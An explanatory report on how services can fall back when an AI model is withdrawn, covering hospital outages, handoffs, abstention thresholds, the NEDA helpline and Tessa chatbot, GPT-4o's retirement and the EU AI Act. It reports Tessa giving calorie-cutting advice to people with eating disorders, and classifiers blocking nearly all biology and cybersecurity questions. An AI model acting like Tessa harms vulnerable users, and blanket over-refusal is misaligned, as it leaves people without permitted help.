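Working by hand can also introduce mistakes. When the prescribing system of an intensive care service in London failed without warning, staff moved every patient's drugs to paper charts. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019), a conference abstract, compared the paper charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions. It found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, even though pharmacists had double-checked 68% of the charts. In five cases, a dose was already overdue when staff wrote the paper chart, and nobody ordered an immediate dose. The abstract doesn't report the unit's usual error rate, so the number of errors caused by the outage is unknown.

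Larger studies suggest that the average effect on patients is modest. The review *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use* describes a comparison in which surgical patients exposed to a record outage spent 10% longer in the operating room (an extra 18 minutes for a three-hour operation) and 4% longer in the hospital afterward.

Having a written procedure often isn't enough. Among 80,381 hospital safety reports, 76 explicitly described an event linked to an outage of the patient record system. In 35 of these, the hospital had no outage procedure or staff didn't follow it. Staff carried out the procedure successfully in only 21, and the other 20 reports indicated neither. Nearly half of the 76 events involved laboratory orders or results, and many involved patient mix-ups.

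These reports can't show how often procedures fail, because staff have less reason to report an outage that went smoothly. They also miss many errors. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, respondents had formally reported about 70% of incidents involving system reliability but only 37% of patient identification errors. Mix-ups between patients may therefore be more common during outages than the reports suggest.

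A hospital that withdraws an AI model usually loses less than these hospitals did. A triage nurse without her model can still see the patient's history, drugs and test results, and the laboratory still works, so computer outages exaggerate the difficulty of working without a model. But they may understate the effect on judgment. Doctors who use a records system still practice making decisions every day, whereas a triage model helps make the decisions. Staff working on paper also know which facts they are missing, but a nurse who has come to rely on a model may not notice that her own judgment has become worse.

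### Taking over without the context

Skilled people can still fail if they take over without knowing what is going on. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. They put the aircraft into a stall, and less than four and a half minutes later it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found in their final report (2012) that the copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

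Staff sometimes don't know that they need to take over. *Health Information Technology–Related Loss of Central Surveillance Data* (Jabin, 2026) describes a heart intensive care unit whose central monitoring system lost its server connection at about 11 a.m. and again at about 1 p.m. on January 18, 2026. No alarm sounded, and staff discovered the problem at 4 p.m., when they tried to review recordings and found that there were none. A trained colleague then followed the restart instructions, but the system froze and the IT department had to restart it. Jabin found no confirmed harm to patients, though the missing data made this hard to check.

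Facts can also get lost when both the old and the new team are working normally. Walsh, Metaxa and Mehta (2019), in *Transfer of care of medicines in a large teaching hospital*, followed 79 patients who moved from intensive care to ordinary wards with an incompatible prescribing system. Each patient had a discharge letter listing their drugs, but ward staff had to prescribe everything again. In the first 24 hours, patients missed 269 of 1,145 doses (23%) by mistake, including 104 doses of critical drugs such as antibiotics. About a third of the missed doses were due before anyone had written the ward's drug chart. A handoff summary should therefore put urgent tasks and their deadlines first, because the person who receives it may not have time to read the rest.

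The pathology outage shows why the history of a case matters as well as its current state. Junior doctors could not look up patients' earlier results, so they couldn't tell whether an abnormal kidney test was new or normal for that person. One said some patients quite possibly received fluids they didn't need.

In customer support, the lost context is easy to estimate. If an assistant settles 700 contacts an hour and each lasts five minutes, about 58 conversations are under way at any moment (700 × 5 / 60). If a person needs three extra minutes to reconstruct each one, staff spend about three hours recovering from a sudden withdrawal. That is small compared with the queue that builds up afterward. The duplicated or missed refunds mentioned earlier are a more serious risk.

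### Regular work without the model

The evidence that occasional unassisted work is enough to preserve a skill is weak. The Polish doctors did 47% of their procedures without AI in the months after its introduction, far more than most hospitals would schedule for practice. If AI did cause the fall in detection, frequent unassisted work failed to prevent it.

What people do during that practice may matter more than how often they do it. A nurse could choose a triage level before she sees the model's recommendation. She would then make the decision herself for every patient, and the model could still catch her mistakes. Dispatch nurses in the Swedish ambulance trial already worked in this order. Sánchez also describes forming a view first as a sound way to rely on AI, but presents this as an untested concept. Deciding first probably takes longer than accepting a recommendation, and some nurses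 will enter a hasty guess to get to the model's answer.

Feedback is harder to provide than practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 800 unassisted procedures before the change and another 800 after it, which would take one doctor far too long. With 100 procedures in each period, chance alone moves a doctor's detection rate by about five percentage points on average. Chance could therefore explain why three of the experienced Norwegian doctors got worse and three got better. Managers can track a whole department this way, but they shouldn't use such figures to judge one person.

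Triage nurses can get faster feedback from cases with agreed answers. A senior nurse could choose ten recent patients a month, hide the model's recommendations, and discuss the levels her colleagues assign. The simulator study suggests including patients whose condition is hard to recognize, because the pilots had kept their routine skills. This exercise doesn't replace full drills, which test whether the whole department can cope.

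### Teaching new staff the manual method

The experiments with learners suggest teaching the manual method before people have access to the model, or at least giving them a version that withholds the answer. The Norwegian trial's entry requirement of 100 procedures is a rough precedent for how much practice to require. A triage desk that sees 160 patients a day sees 100 in about 15 hours, so a new nurse could reach that number in two shifts with an experienced colleague beside her. Nobody has shown that 100 is the right number for triage, so she should continue until the triage levels she assigns usually match her colleague's.

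In customer support, new agents may never see the easy questions because the assistant answers them. They would then have to learn the standard refund process during an outage, with hundreds of people waiting. A department can avoid this by sending new agents a share of ordinary contacts in their first weeks. If 20 trainees each handle 50 of these contacts, they handle 1,000 in total, which is about an hour and a half of work for a model that settles 700 an hour.

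Staff who remember working without the model can help write the training material, and a department should ask them before they leave. It should still check their methods, because old habits may conflict with current rules.

### Handoff summaries

Structured handoffs have stronger evidence than the other remedies. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Starmer and colleagues studied nine hospitals that taught junior doctors I-PASS, a method for passing on patients at the end of a shift. The doctor gives the severity of the illness, a summary of the patient, a list of actions, and a plan for what might go wrong. The person taking over then repeats the main points back. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100, and handoffs took no longer than before. This was a before-and-after study of a whole program that included training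 and observation, so the handoff method alone may not explain the whole drop in errors.

A support assistant could use the same structure. Its summary would state how urgent the problem is, what the customer wants and when each promised action is due, in addition to the record of completed and pending actions that the service needs anyway. The human agent can't check the summary with a model that has failed, so they have to confirm the main points with the customer. That takes much less time than asking the customer to start again.

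Staff also need access to the underlying facts. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* reports that when a hospital with 1,936 inpatients shut down its information system for about 90 minutes at night to upgrade it, 260 people used a separate program to look up information. This was an easy test, because they had advance notice and the hospital issued only 22 prescriptions during the outage. The program would be even more useful in an unplanned failure, provided it doesn't depend on the same servers.

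An assistant has to save a summary of the conversation every few messages, because it can't write one after it has gone offline. If the company withdrew the assistant because it gave wrong answers or an attacker was steering it, the summary may be wrong too. The human agent should then rely on the customer's messages and the payment records, and treat anything the assistant wrote as unconfirmed.

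## Refusing requests or closing the service

If no other model, rule or person can do the work well enough, a service can decline to do it. It can refuse a single case, such as a billing question its assistant can't settle, or a class of cases, as when a support department announces that it will handle only stolen cards and lost passwords until Monday. It can also close altogether. To refuse single cases sensibly, a service has to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong. To refuse a class, it needs only a list of what it won't handle. If it closes, people need somewhere else to go.

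### Abstention and Chow's rule

Engineers use the term abstention for refusing a single case. It is useful when an operator only partly trusts a model, such as a replacement that has not yet handled live cases. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, a model classified 1,000 brain scans and got 34 wrong, an error rate of 3.4%. The researchers then applied a rule that withheld 18 predictions as uncertain, 12 of which were wrong. Coverage, the share of scans still answered, was 98.2%. The 982 remaining answers contained 22 errors, so the selective risk, or error rate among those answers, was 2.24%.

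Whether to withhold more depends on what errors and refusals cost. Chow's rule, named after the engineer C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, gives the limit. Suppose a wrong answer costs E, a refusal costs R, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the chance of error is p, answering costs p × E on average, and refusing always costs R. Answering is cheaper when:

p × E < R, or p < R / E

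If the penalty is 5 for a refusal and 100 for an error, the highest acceptable chance of error is 5 / 100, or 5%. The system should answer when the chance is 4% and refuse when it is 6%.

At those costs, the 1,000 scans would cost 3,400 with no refusals and 2,290 with 18 refusals (22 errors × 100 + 18 refusals × 5). Two-thirds of the withheld predictions were wrong, far above the 5% limit, so the hospital would probably gain by withholding more. Withholding all 1,000 would cost 5,000, more than never refusing.

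R changes with circumstances. When the people who take refused cases already have a long queue, each refusal leads to a longer wait and does more harm. If R rises from 5 to 30, the limit rises to 30%. A threshold that works on a quiet afternoon may therefore send those people far too many cases during an outage.

### Whether models know when they are likely to be wrong

Chow's rule needs an accurate estimate of p, the chance of error, and language models tend to give one that is too low. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a model estimates its chance of error at 4% when the true chance is 12%, a 5% limit lets through answers it should block. An operator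 can correct for this by grouping past answers by stated confidence, measuring the error rate in each group, and using those rates as p.

Part of the problem is that most tests give no credit for declining, so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests state a confidence target in their instructions. For a 5% limit on errors, the target would be 95%, and a test could give one point for a correct answer, nothing for a refusal and minus 19 for an error. These scores match the target because a model that is exactly 95% sure would gain nothing on average by answering (0.95 − 0.05 × 19 = 0).

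Getting a model to follow such a target is harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier training method that failed to produce different behavior for different targets, and presents a new one meant to fix this. A separate program can also select which answers to show. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes one trained for a 14-billion-parameter model. On one set of trivia questions, it showed more answers with fewer errors than a filter based on calibrated confidence. The study did not establish that this result holds for other questions, so a company would have to test such a program on its own customers' questions.

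The strongest current models still answer many questions they should decline. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of hard factual questions, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong). It therefore got about 12% wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 9%. If a refusal costs 5 and a wrong answer costs 100, the model's responses to 100 such questions would cost about 1,245, while refusing all of them would cost 500. Most customers ask easier questions, but a service with those costs shouldn't rely on the model's own judgment of when to decline. The test also penalizes errors less than a hospital would, because it deducts as much for an error as it awards for a correct answer, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

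Some models decline far more readily than others. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fails to give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one 4% of the time, whereas Fable 5.2 does so more than half the time. But a model that refused everything would score 0% on this measure, so an operator also needs to check how many requests the model answers.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tests abstention more directly, by removing key details from medical exam questions and adding an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 78% of the questions they reviewed. The model abstained on only 13% of the questions where it should have, although 71% of its abstentions were justified. These percentages would fit a sample of just 49 questions, with 5 correct abstentions out of 38 that were warranted, so the true rate could be well above or below 13%.

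Machcha and colleagues found that offering an explicit option to abstain helped more than anything else they tried. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had found in *AbstentionBench* that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though the 20 models they tested are now old. A service should therefore include "I can't tell from this" among the answers its model can choose.

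*EARS* (2026) points out that tests like these also leave out reasons for declining that are specific to one service. For example, a support assistant may know the refund policy but have no access to the customer's account.

### Which cases people receive

Letting a model abstain when it is unsure can make it much more accurate on the cases it answers without making it safe to use unsupervised. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images of the digestive tract at a changed resolution. The model was 68% accurate on all images and 85% accurate on the quarter it was most confident about. Most of that gain came from correctly recognizing normal images. The model still missed 39% of the abnormal images in the confident quarter.

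The cases a model hands to people are also harder than average. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, withholding the 30% of cases where the model was least confident cut complete failures from 28.8% to 7.2%. The 35 withheld cases had a median tumor volume of 1.9 milliliters, so doctors would receive mostly the small tumors that are easiest to miss. A hospital that plans staffing from the average time per scan will assign too few people to review them.

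A system can also hand over the cases that a person is more likely than the model to get right. In learning to defer, a program learns from past cases which of the two is more likely to be right, and routes each new case accordingly. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested this on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A program that chose only between the AI and an unaided radiologist did no better than this. When the program could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy reached 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to people.

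A version of the best program that was given only the disease in question, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital could replace the program with a printed list of who should read for each of the 14 diseases. The evidence is still limited because the researchers had to pool the radiologists' readings into one imaginary expert. They found the same pattern in two larger datasets, but they had simulated the AI help in those.

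*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* applies a related idea to emergency triage, using a second model to hide the first one's weak recommendations. The study used simulated clinicians. In one version, they accepted all advice about patients who were elderly, seriously ill or on many medications, and a fifth of the advice about other patients. Real nurses may behave differently, especially if they take a missing recommendation to mean that the patient is fine.

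### Refusing a class of cases

A rule that refuses a whole subject is easier to write and announce, but an average can hide how much it removes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was new, its classifiers blocked nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. When each refusal was counted as a failure instead of letting an older model answer, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%. A support department that stops handling one rare kind of request may likewise see no change in its monthly figures, even though customers with that problem get no help. It should count refusals separately for each kind of request.

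### The NEDA helpline and Tessa

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, lost both its human-staffed helpline and a chatbot within weeks in 2023. The order of events matters when reading the many accounts that say the chatbot replaced the helpline and then failed.

- On March 31, NEDA told its five helpline staff that they would lose their jobs in June. An email to volunteers the same day described a "pivot" to a chatbot called Tessa.
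- In May, NEDA closed the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years.
- On May 30, NEDA took Tessa offline. Less than 24 hours earlier, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, had sent it screenshots in which Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day.
- On June 7, NEDA's chief executive said that the helpline and Tessa had been "two separate decisions" and that Tessa was never meant to offer the same human connection.

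The dates come from Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) and WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year. After May 30, NEDA still offered a screening tool and a map of resources, and it had already been directing people in crisis to 988, the national suicide and crisis line. But people could no longer talk to someone at NEDA about an eating disorder. NEDA's statement on Tessa did not mention whether a human helpline would return, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*.

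Demand for the helpline had more than doubled during the pandemic. Before it closed, 46% of first contacts got no immediate response, and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days. NEDA also argued that its volunteers had no training for the growing number of callers in crisis. Staff saw another motive, because the layoffs came four days after they formally notified NEDA of their vote to unionize. NEDA denied a connection.

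Tessa had originally used only prewritten answers. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran it, added a feature that generated new ones. Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, and NEDA said nobody had told it. The scripted version would have been an obvious fallback, but it had faults too. When it asked one user for a small healthy eating goal and the user wrote "Don't eat", it congratulated them. A human helpline, though slow, would have been a better fallback than either version of the chatbot if it had stayed open as the main service for Tessa's first few months.

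### Four ways a mental health chatbot can end

*Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* describes four kinds of ending.

| | Users have warning | Users have no warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | Guided offboarding: the service winds down toward an announced date | Silent discontinuation: an update changes how the chatbot behaves |
| **Unplanned** | Emergency offboarding: a security incident forces a stop after brief notice | Abrupt loss: the servers fail or the company goes bankrupt |

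The paper counts a chatbot as having ended if it is shut down, or if it stays online but responds so differently that users feel they have lost it.

For planned endings, the paper recommends repeated reminders of the date, gradually less frequent contact, and referrals to other help. Users at high risk, such as those with suicidal thoughts, would get a longer wind-down and, where possible, a person to check on them. If there is no time for this, a short closing message should explain why the service is ending and list crisis lines. Users should also be able to download their conversations and a plan for coping without the chatbot. The service would have to provide these copies while it is still running, because it could not do so after a server failure.

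Nobody has tested these proposals as a whole. The supporting evidence comes largely from human therapy. In one study, clients reported feeling better prepared when they and the counselor had agreed to stop. Telling people at the start that a chatbot may disappear could make them less willing to engage with it. In response to this objection, the paper cites lower dropout rates in time-limited therapy than in open-ended therapy, though it notes that chatbots may differ. A harder problem is that many of these chatbots exist because no clinician is available, so a plan that depends on clinicians will often fail.

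### The removal of GPT-4o

The largest public reaction to the loss of a model came when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, which it did twice. It first removed the model without warning in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after protests. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, and did so. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, or 100,000 people for every hundred million users, but more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to Small (2026).

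*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described work that depended on it. Many users also objected to having no choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examined 61,846 posts over eight months. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about alternatives.

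Both studies collected posts with the campaign's own hashtag, and Lai's came from just 381 accounts. They show why people protested, but not how many users were distressed or whether anyone's health suffered. Users may also have been wrong about what they had lost. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that claim and concluded that empathy had not changed.

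There were more posts around the February retirement than in August, even though users had two weeks' notice in February. This doesn't show that notice is useless, because the people still using GPT-4o by then were probably the most attached to it, and they had time to organize. The #keep4o movement complained in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that the notice was too short and that OpenAI had broken earlier promises. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users spent the time building their own versions of the model.

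Few people will grieve the loss of a billing assistant, but a business customer may have built its routine around one and need time to change it. The 13% whose work depended on GPT-4o are therefore a closer parallel for most services.

### When refusing is right

Refusal is the right fallback when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer and the person can get help elsewhere. For example, a caller might ask a pharmacy's AI assistant whether to double a missed dose of a blood thinner. A wrong answer could cause serious bleeding, and at 2 p.m. a pharmacist can answer within minutes, so the assistant should decline and transfer the call. Declining is much riskier at 2 a.m., when the pharmacy is closed and the caller has no other number to call.

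If an emergency dispatch center turns away a call about a cardiac arrest, the patient is likely to die, which is about as bad as any mistake the center could make. In Chow's terms, the harm of refusing (R) is nearly as large as the harm of an error (E), so refusing is better only when the chance of error is close to 100%. A model within the center can still abstain, because a dispatcher then decides, but the center itself has to answer the call or pass it to another center that will.

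Operators may be tempted to refuse too often, because a wrong answer appears in the service's own records, where a lawyer can find it, while the harm from a refusal happens outside the service. The alternative they suggest may also be unavailable to the user. Only about 20% of people with eating disorders get formal treatment, according to the psychologist who led development of the Tessa chatbot, so "ask your doctor" would leave many of them without help. But a service that keeps answering badly may stop people from looking for better help. Tessa's diet tips were worse than no answer for someone recovering from an eating disorder, even though few alternatives existed.

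### What a good refusal contains

A good refusal says what is unavailable, gives an alternative that works, and records the request. For example, a bank's assistant might write, "I can't tell whether this charge is a mistake. I've sent your question to our billing team, and they will reply by 3 p.m. tomorrow. Your reference is 4417. If you didn't make this payment, block your card here now." A message such as "Something went wrong, please try again later" does none of this and encourages the customer to send the same request again.

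While a service is refusing requests, someone has to check that the alternative it offers works. Waymo's hotline, for example, left callers on hold during the San Francisco blackout. The service can call its alternative number every hour and change the refusal message if nobody answers.

Services need to take care when recording requests about private subjects. One 11-year-old who contacted NEDA's helpline was terrified of talking to her parents about her eating disorder, and a call back to the family's phone could have exposed her. A health service should show the crisis number before asking for anything, and should let people choose how it contacts them or leave no details. Each week, staff can contact a small sample of the people who left details and ask whether they got help.

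## Choosing a fallback for a given service

Most services could use more than one fallback, and the best choice depends on why the model is off and for how long. An operator can make most of this decision in advance, in four steps:

1. Set the impact tolerance, both for time and for error.
2. Strike out the options that the reason for the withdrawal rules out.
3. Compare the expected harm of the options that remain.
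4. Put them in order, so that staff know what to use first and what to try if it fails.

### Setting tolerances for time and error

A service's time tolerance needs to include both how long the service can run with nothing in the model's place (a few minutes for a triage desk) and how long it can run on the fallback before the extra work exhausts the staff.

Shelby's proposed limit on errors should apply to the fallback as well as the model, because a patient ranked too low is in as much danger whether a tired nurse or the model made the mistake. Suppose that before a department had its model, nurses gave 10% of patients a dangerously low triage level. The department might accept up to 12% while the model is withdrawn, and also require that nine in ten patients see a nurse within 30 minutes.

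These limits can rule out an option before it is compared with others. In the earlier example of a triage desk with ten arrivals an hour, patients waited 25 minutes on average when one nurse worked without the model. Under the same queueing assumptions, 31% would wait more than 30 minutes. One nurse with a paper chart would therefore miss the department's tolerance even if she assigned every triage level correctly.

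### Options that the reason rules out

Each of the four reasons for withdrawing a model rules out different fallbacks. After an outage or an attack, the fallback cannot use any of the affected systems. If the model was withdrawn because of errors, the fallback cannot be a model that would make the same errors.

The fallbacks available after a legal order depend on what the order covers. The US order of June 2026 applied to two named products (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), so customers could use another Anthropic model. An order covering every model with a certain ability might have left them with only rule-based systems and human staff.

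When a model becomes unavailable, staff often don't know why at first. The first fallback should therefore be one they can use whichever of the likely causes turns out to be true, which usually means written rules and the people already on shift. Once staff know the cause, they can switch to an option that works better but would have been risky before they knew.

### Services rebuilt around a model

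A fallback that looks usable may not work, because the service has changed since it adopted the model. Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, interviewed 35 people involved with AI in English health care between 2019 and 2021. They pointed out that hospitals extensively redesign care around what a particular tool does. For example, a scan result that used to take several weeks may now arrive within seconds, while the patient is still in the room. Replacing the tool is therefore not straightforward, and losing it could quickly disrupt a patient's whole course of care.

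Suppose an eye clinic scans 40 patients a day, and an AI tool reads the scans so that staff can discuss the results in the same visit. If the clinic withdraws the tool and specialists take a week to return each result, all 40 patients need a second appointment. Ten working days without the tool would create 400 extra appointments, even if the specialists read every scan correctly. The clinic's fallback has to include rooms and staff for those appointments as well as specialists to read the scans.

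Some interviewees also worried that hospitals would not keep enough backup staff, or would come to rely on functions that no person could perform. They worried much less about systems where a person eventually reviews every case. One clinician preferred to use AI for conditions where doctors have several chances to notice a missed diagnosis. Such a service can also use a weaker fallback, since a later check may catch the fallback's mistakes.

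About half of the interviewees were regulators or worked for national bodies, and Macrae did not study a case in which a tool was withdrawn. The interviews are better evidence of how hospitals adapt to these tools than of how much harm losing them would do. But the emergency departments that Levin and colleagues studied changed in a similar way, taking in more patients after they introduced a triage model.

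### Calculating expected harm

For each remaining option, an operator can estimate:

Expected harm = (1 − p) × N × (e × h1 + d × h2) + p × N × h3

N is the number of cases during the withdrawal. If the fallback works, a share e of the cases get a wrong decision, each causing harm h1, and a share d get a late answer or none, each causing harm h2. The fallback has a chance p of failing when staff turn to it, and then every case results in harm h3. Closing the service fits the same formula, with e at zero and d at 100%.

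In a made-up triage example, ten patients an hour arrive in the evening and 160 over a whole day. The department counts a wait of more than 30 minutes as one unit of harm and a dangerously low triage level as ten. If the fallback fails, staff see patients in order of arrival. Suppose this does as much harm as giving 30% of them a dangerously low level and making everyone wait too long. Then h3 is 0.3 × 10 + 1, or 4. The department has two options:

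- **Two nurses use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI).** The second nurse is already in the building, so they can start at once. They give 10% of patients a dangerously low level, and almost nobody waits more than 30 minutes. There is a 1% chance that they can't do the work, perhaps because both have to help with a resuscitation.
- **One nurse uses a replacement model.** With its help, she gives 6% of patients a dangerously low level, and 5% wait too long. The model has a 5% chance of failing. Staff also need four hours to connect it and check it on past patients. During that time one nurse uses ESI alone, with a 10% error rate, and 31% of patients wait too long.

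With the two nurses, the expected harm per patient is 0.99 × (0.10 × 10) + 0.01 × 4, or 1.03. With the replacement model, it is 1.34 during the four hours of preparation and 0.95 × (0.06 × 10 + 0.05 × 1) + 0.05 × 4, or 0.82, once the model is running. The table gives the total harm for withdrawals of different lengths, calculated with the same rates day and night for simplicity.

| Option | 4 hours (40 patients) | 1 day (160 patients) | 2 weeks (2,240 patients) |
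|---|---|---|---|
| Two nurses with ESI | 41 | 165 | 2,307 |
| Replacement model, 5% chance of failure | 53 | 152 | 1,852 |
| Replacement model, 20% chance of failure | 53 | 212 | 2,957 |

With a 5% chance of failure, the replacement model is worse for a short withdrawal but becomes the better choice after about 98 patients. The length of the withdrawal matters here only because the model takes time to prepare. N multiplies every term in the formula, so a longer withdrawal can't change the ranking unless e, d or p changes with time. The ranking could also change, for example, if nurses made more mistakes as they tired.

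The ranking also depends heavily on p, the chance that the fallback fails when the main model has just failed. Once the replacement model is running, it does less harm than the two nurses only if p is below about 11%. An operator can easily underestimate p because it can be much higher than the fallback's overall failure rate. In the earlier example, two providers were each down 1% of the time and shared a tenth of their failures. When one was down, the other was also down about 11% of the time, which would cancel the replacement model's advantage.

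The harm scores are matters of judgment, but in this example they make little difference. If the department counted a dangerously low level as 20 units instead of 10, the break-even chance of failure would rise only from 11% to 14%. If the nurses' error rate were 8% instead of 10%, the break-even chance would fall from 11% to 5%. The department would learn more from measuring its nurses' errors than from debating the scores.

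### Putting the options in order

The department can lower the expected harm by using both options. If two nurses take over for the first four hours and the replacement model then starts, the figure over a day is 139, compared with 165 for the nurses alone and 152 for the plan with one nurse and the model.

A good second option also makes an unreliable first one a better choice. If the two nurses can return as soon as the replacement model fails, the harm from a failure is 1.03 per patient instead of 4. Even with a 20% chance of failure, the expected harm is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 1.03, or 0.73 per patient, which is still less than using the nurses throughout. This works only if someone notices the failure at once and the second nurse hasn't gone home. If the replacement model gives bad advice for six hours before anyone notices, the backup doesn't help the patients it advised during that time.

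The plan should therefore include a trigger for each move down the list, such as an average wait above 20 minutes or three failed checks in a row. It should also exclude any option that exceeds one of the tolerances, even if its expected harm is low, because a good average can hide a small group of patients who do very badly.

### First and second fallbacks for the four services

The table applies the method to the four services. Its tolerances are rough judgments based on how each service works, and no regulator has set them.

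| Service | Tolerance | First fallback | Second fallback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage | A gap of a few minutes; about as many dangerously low levels as before the model | Nurses using ESI, with a second nurse at the desk | A replacement model, after checks on recent patients | Nurses may be out of practice, and queues may grow |
| Emergency dispatch | A gap of seconds; almost no missed cardiac arrests | Call-takers using structured questions, on screen or on cards | A neighboring center that takes the overflow | A storm can overload both centers |
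| Customer support | Minutes for a stolen card, a day for a bill; no wrong payments | A menu and fixed answers, with staff taking urgent cases | Another provider's model, with a prompt tested for it | The backlog can take days to clear |
| Grid forecasting | A gap of an hour or two; errors smaller than the reserve | A simple forecast and extra reserve | Another company's forecast | Both forecasts can miss an abrupt change in the weather |

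None of the first fallbacks depends on another AI provider, so staff can start using them before they know why the model is off. When the cause is clearly an outage at its provider, a support department may want to reverse the order of its fallbacks, because a second provider's model could settle most contacts within seconds, while the fixed answers in the earlier example left 5,500 of 10,000 questions for staff. A grid operator that already receives an outside forecast could likewise use it first.

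### Shelby's four tiers

A large organization may have dozens of models and can't plan for all of them at once. Shelby's AI Resilience Framework (2026), designed for financial firms, helps decide which models need the most attention. A firm first lists every AI component that each important service relies on. Firms often miss some because vendors build AI into products bought for other reasons.

The firm then rates each component on two scales. Criticality is how badly the service suffers if the component fails. Substitutability has three classes. A component is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is *degradable* if the service could continue within its impact tolerance in a reduced form or without AI, and *irreducible* if the service has no workable fallback. The ratings lead to four tiers:

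- **Tier 1: high criticality, irreducible.** The board should know about the risk. The firm needs plans for continuity and for leaving the provider, and should try to create an alternative.
- **Tier 2: high criticality, degradable or substitutable.** The firm sets a tolerance for running without the component and regularly rehearses doing so.
- **Tier 3: low criticality, irreducible.** The firm monitors the component in case important services gradually come to depend on it.
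- **Tier 4: low criticality, substitutable.** Ordinary monitoring is enough.

Shelby argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". In his view, a human fallback counts only if the firm employs people who can still do the work without the AI and who practice it often enough. Otherwise, he considers the component irreducible, even if the firm has documented a fallback.

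The support department in the earlier example has 34 people on shift. Whether they are a real fallback depends on how long a delay the department can tolerate. If customers can wait a week for a reply, it can get through a three-hour outage but not a three-week one, because the backlog grows by 660 contacts every hour.

One of Shelby's examples shows how a component can move into Tier 1 without any change to the model. A firm replaces the fixed rules it used to screen payments with a machine-learning model. The model is degradable as long as the firm maintains the old rules. Discarding them, even as routine cleanup, removes the only fallback and makes the model irreducible.

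Shelby illustrates the proposed framework with three invented cases and does not report results from firms that have used it. He acknowledges that the ratings are qualitative. The framework also gives each component a single class, although substitutability depends on why the component is unavailable. A support assistant may be easy to replace during its provider's outage but impossible to replace after a legal order covering every comparable model. An operator could rate each component separately for an outage, an error, an attack and a legal order, and plan for the worst of the four.

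### What the EU's AI Act requires

AI laws require a way to stop a model more often than they require a fallback. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee such a system be able, as appropriate, to ignore or reverse its output and to halt it safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 26 of the Act requires "deployers", the organizations that use a system, to suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk. They must also promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The article does not require a fallback, but it makes no exception for services without one, so a hospital might have to switch off its triage model even if its nurses were not ready to take over. This gives deployers a strong practical reason to have a fallback.

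Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows, but does not require, providers to achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Recital 75, part of the Act's preamble, describes fail-safe plans as ways for a system to interrupt its operation safely, so a provider with such a plan may still offer nothing to replace the system.

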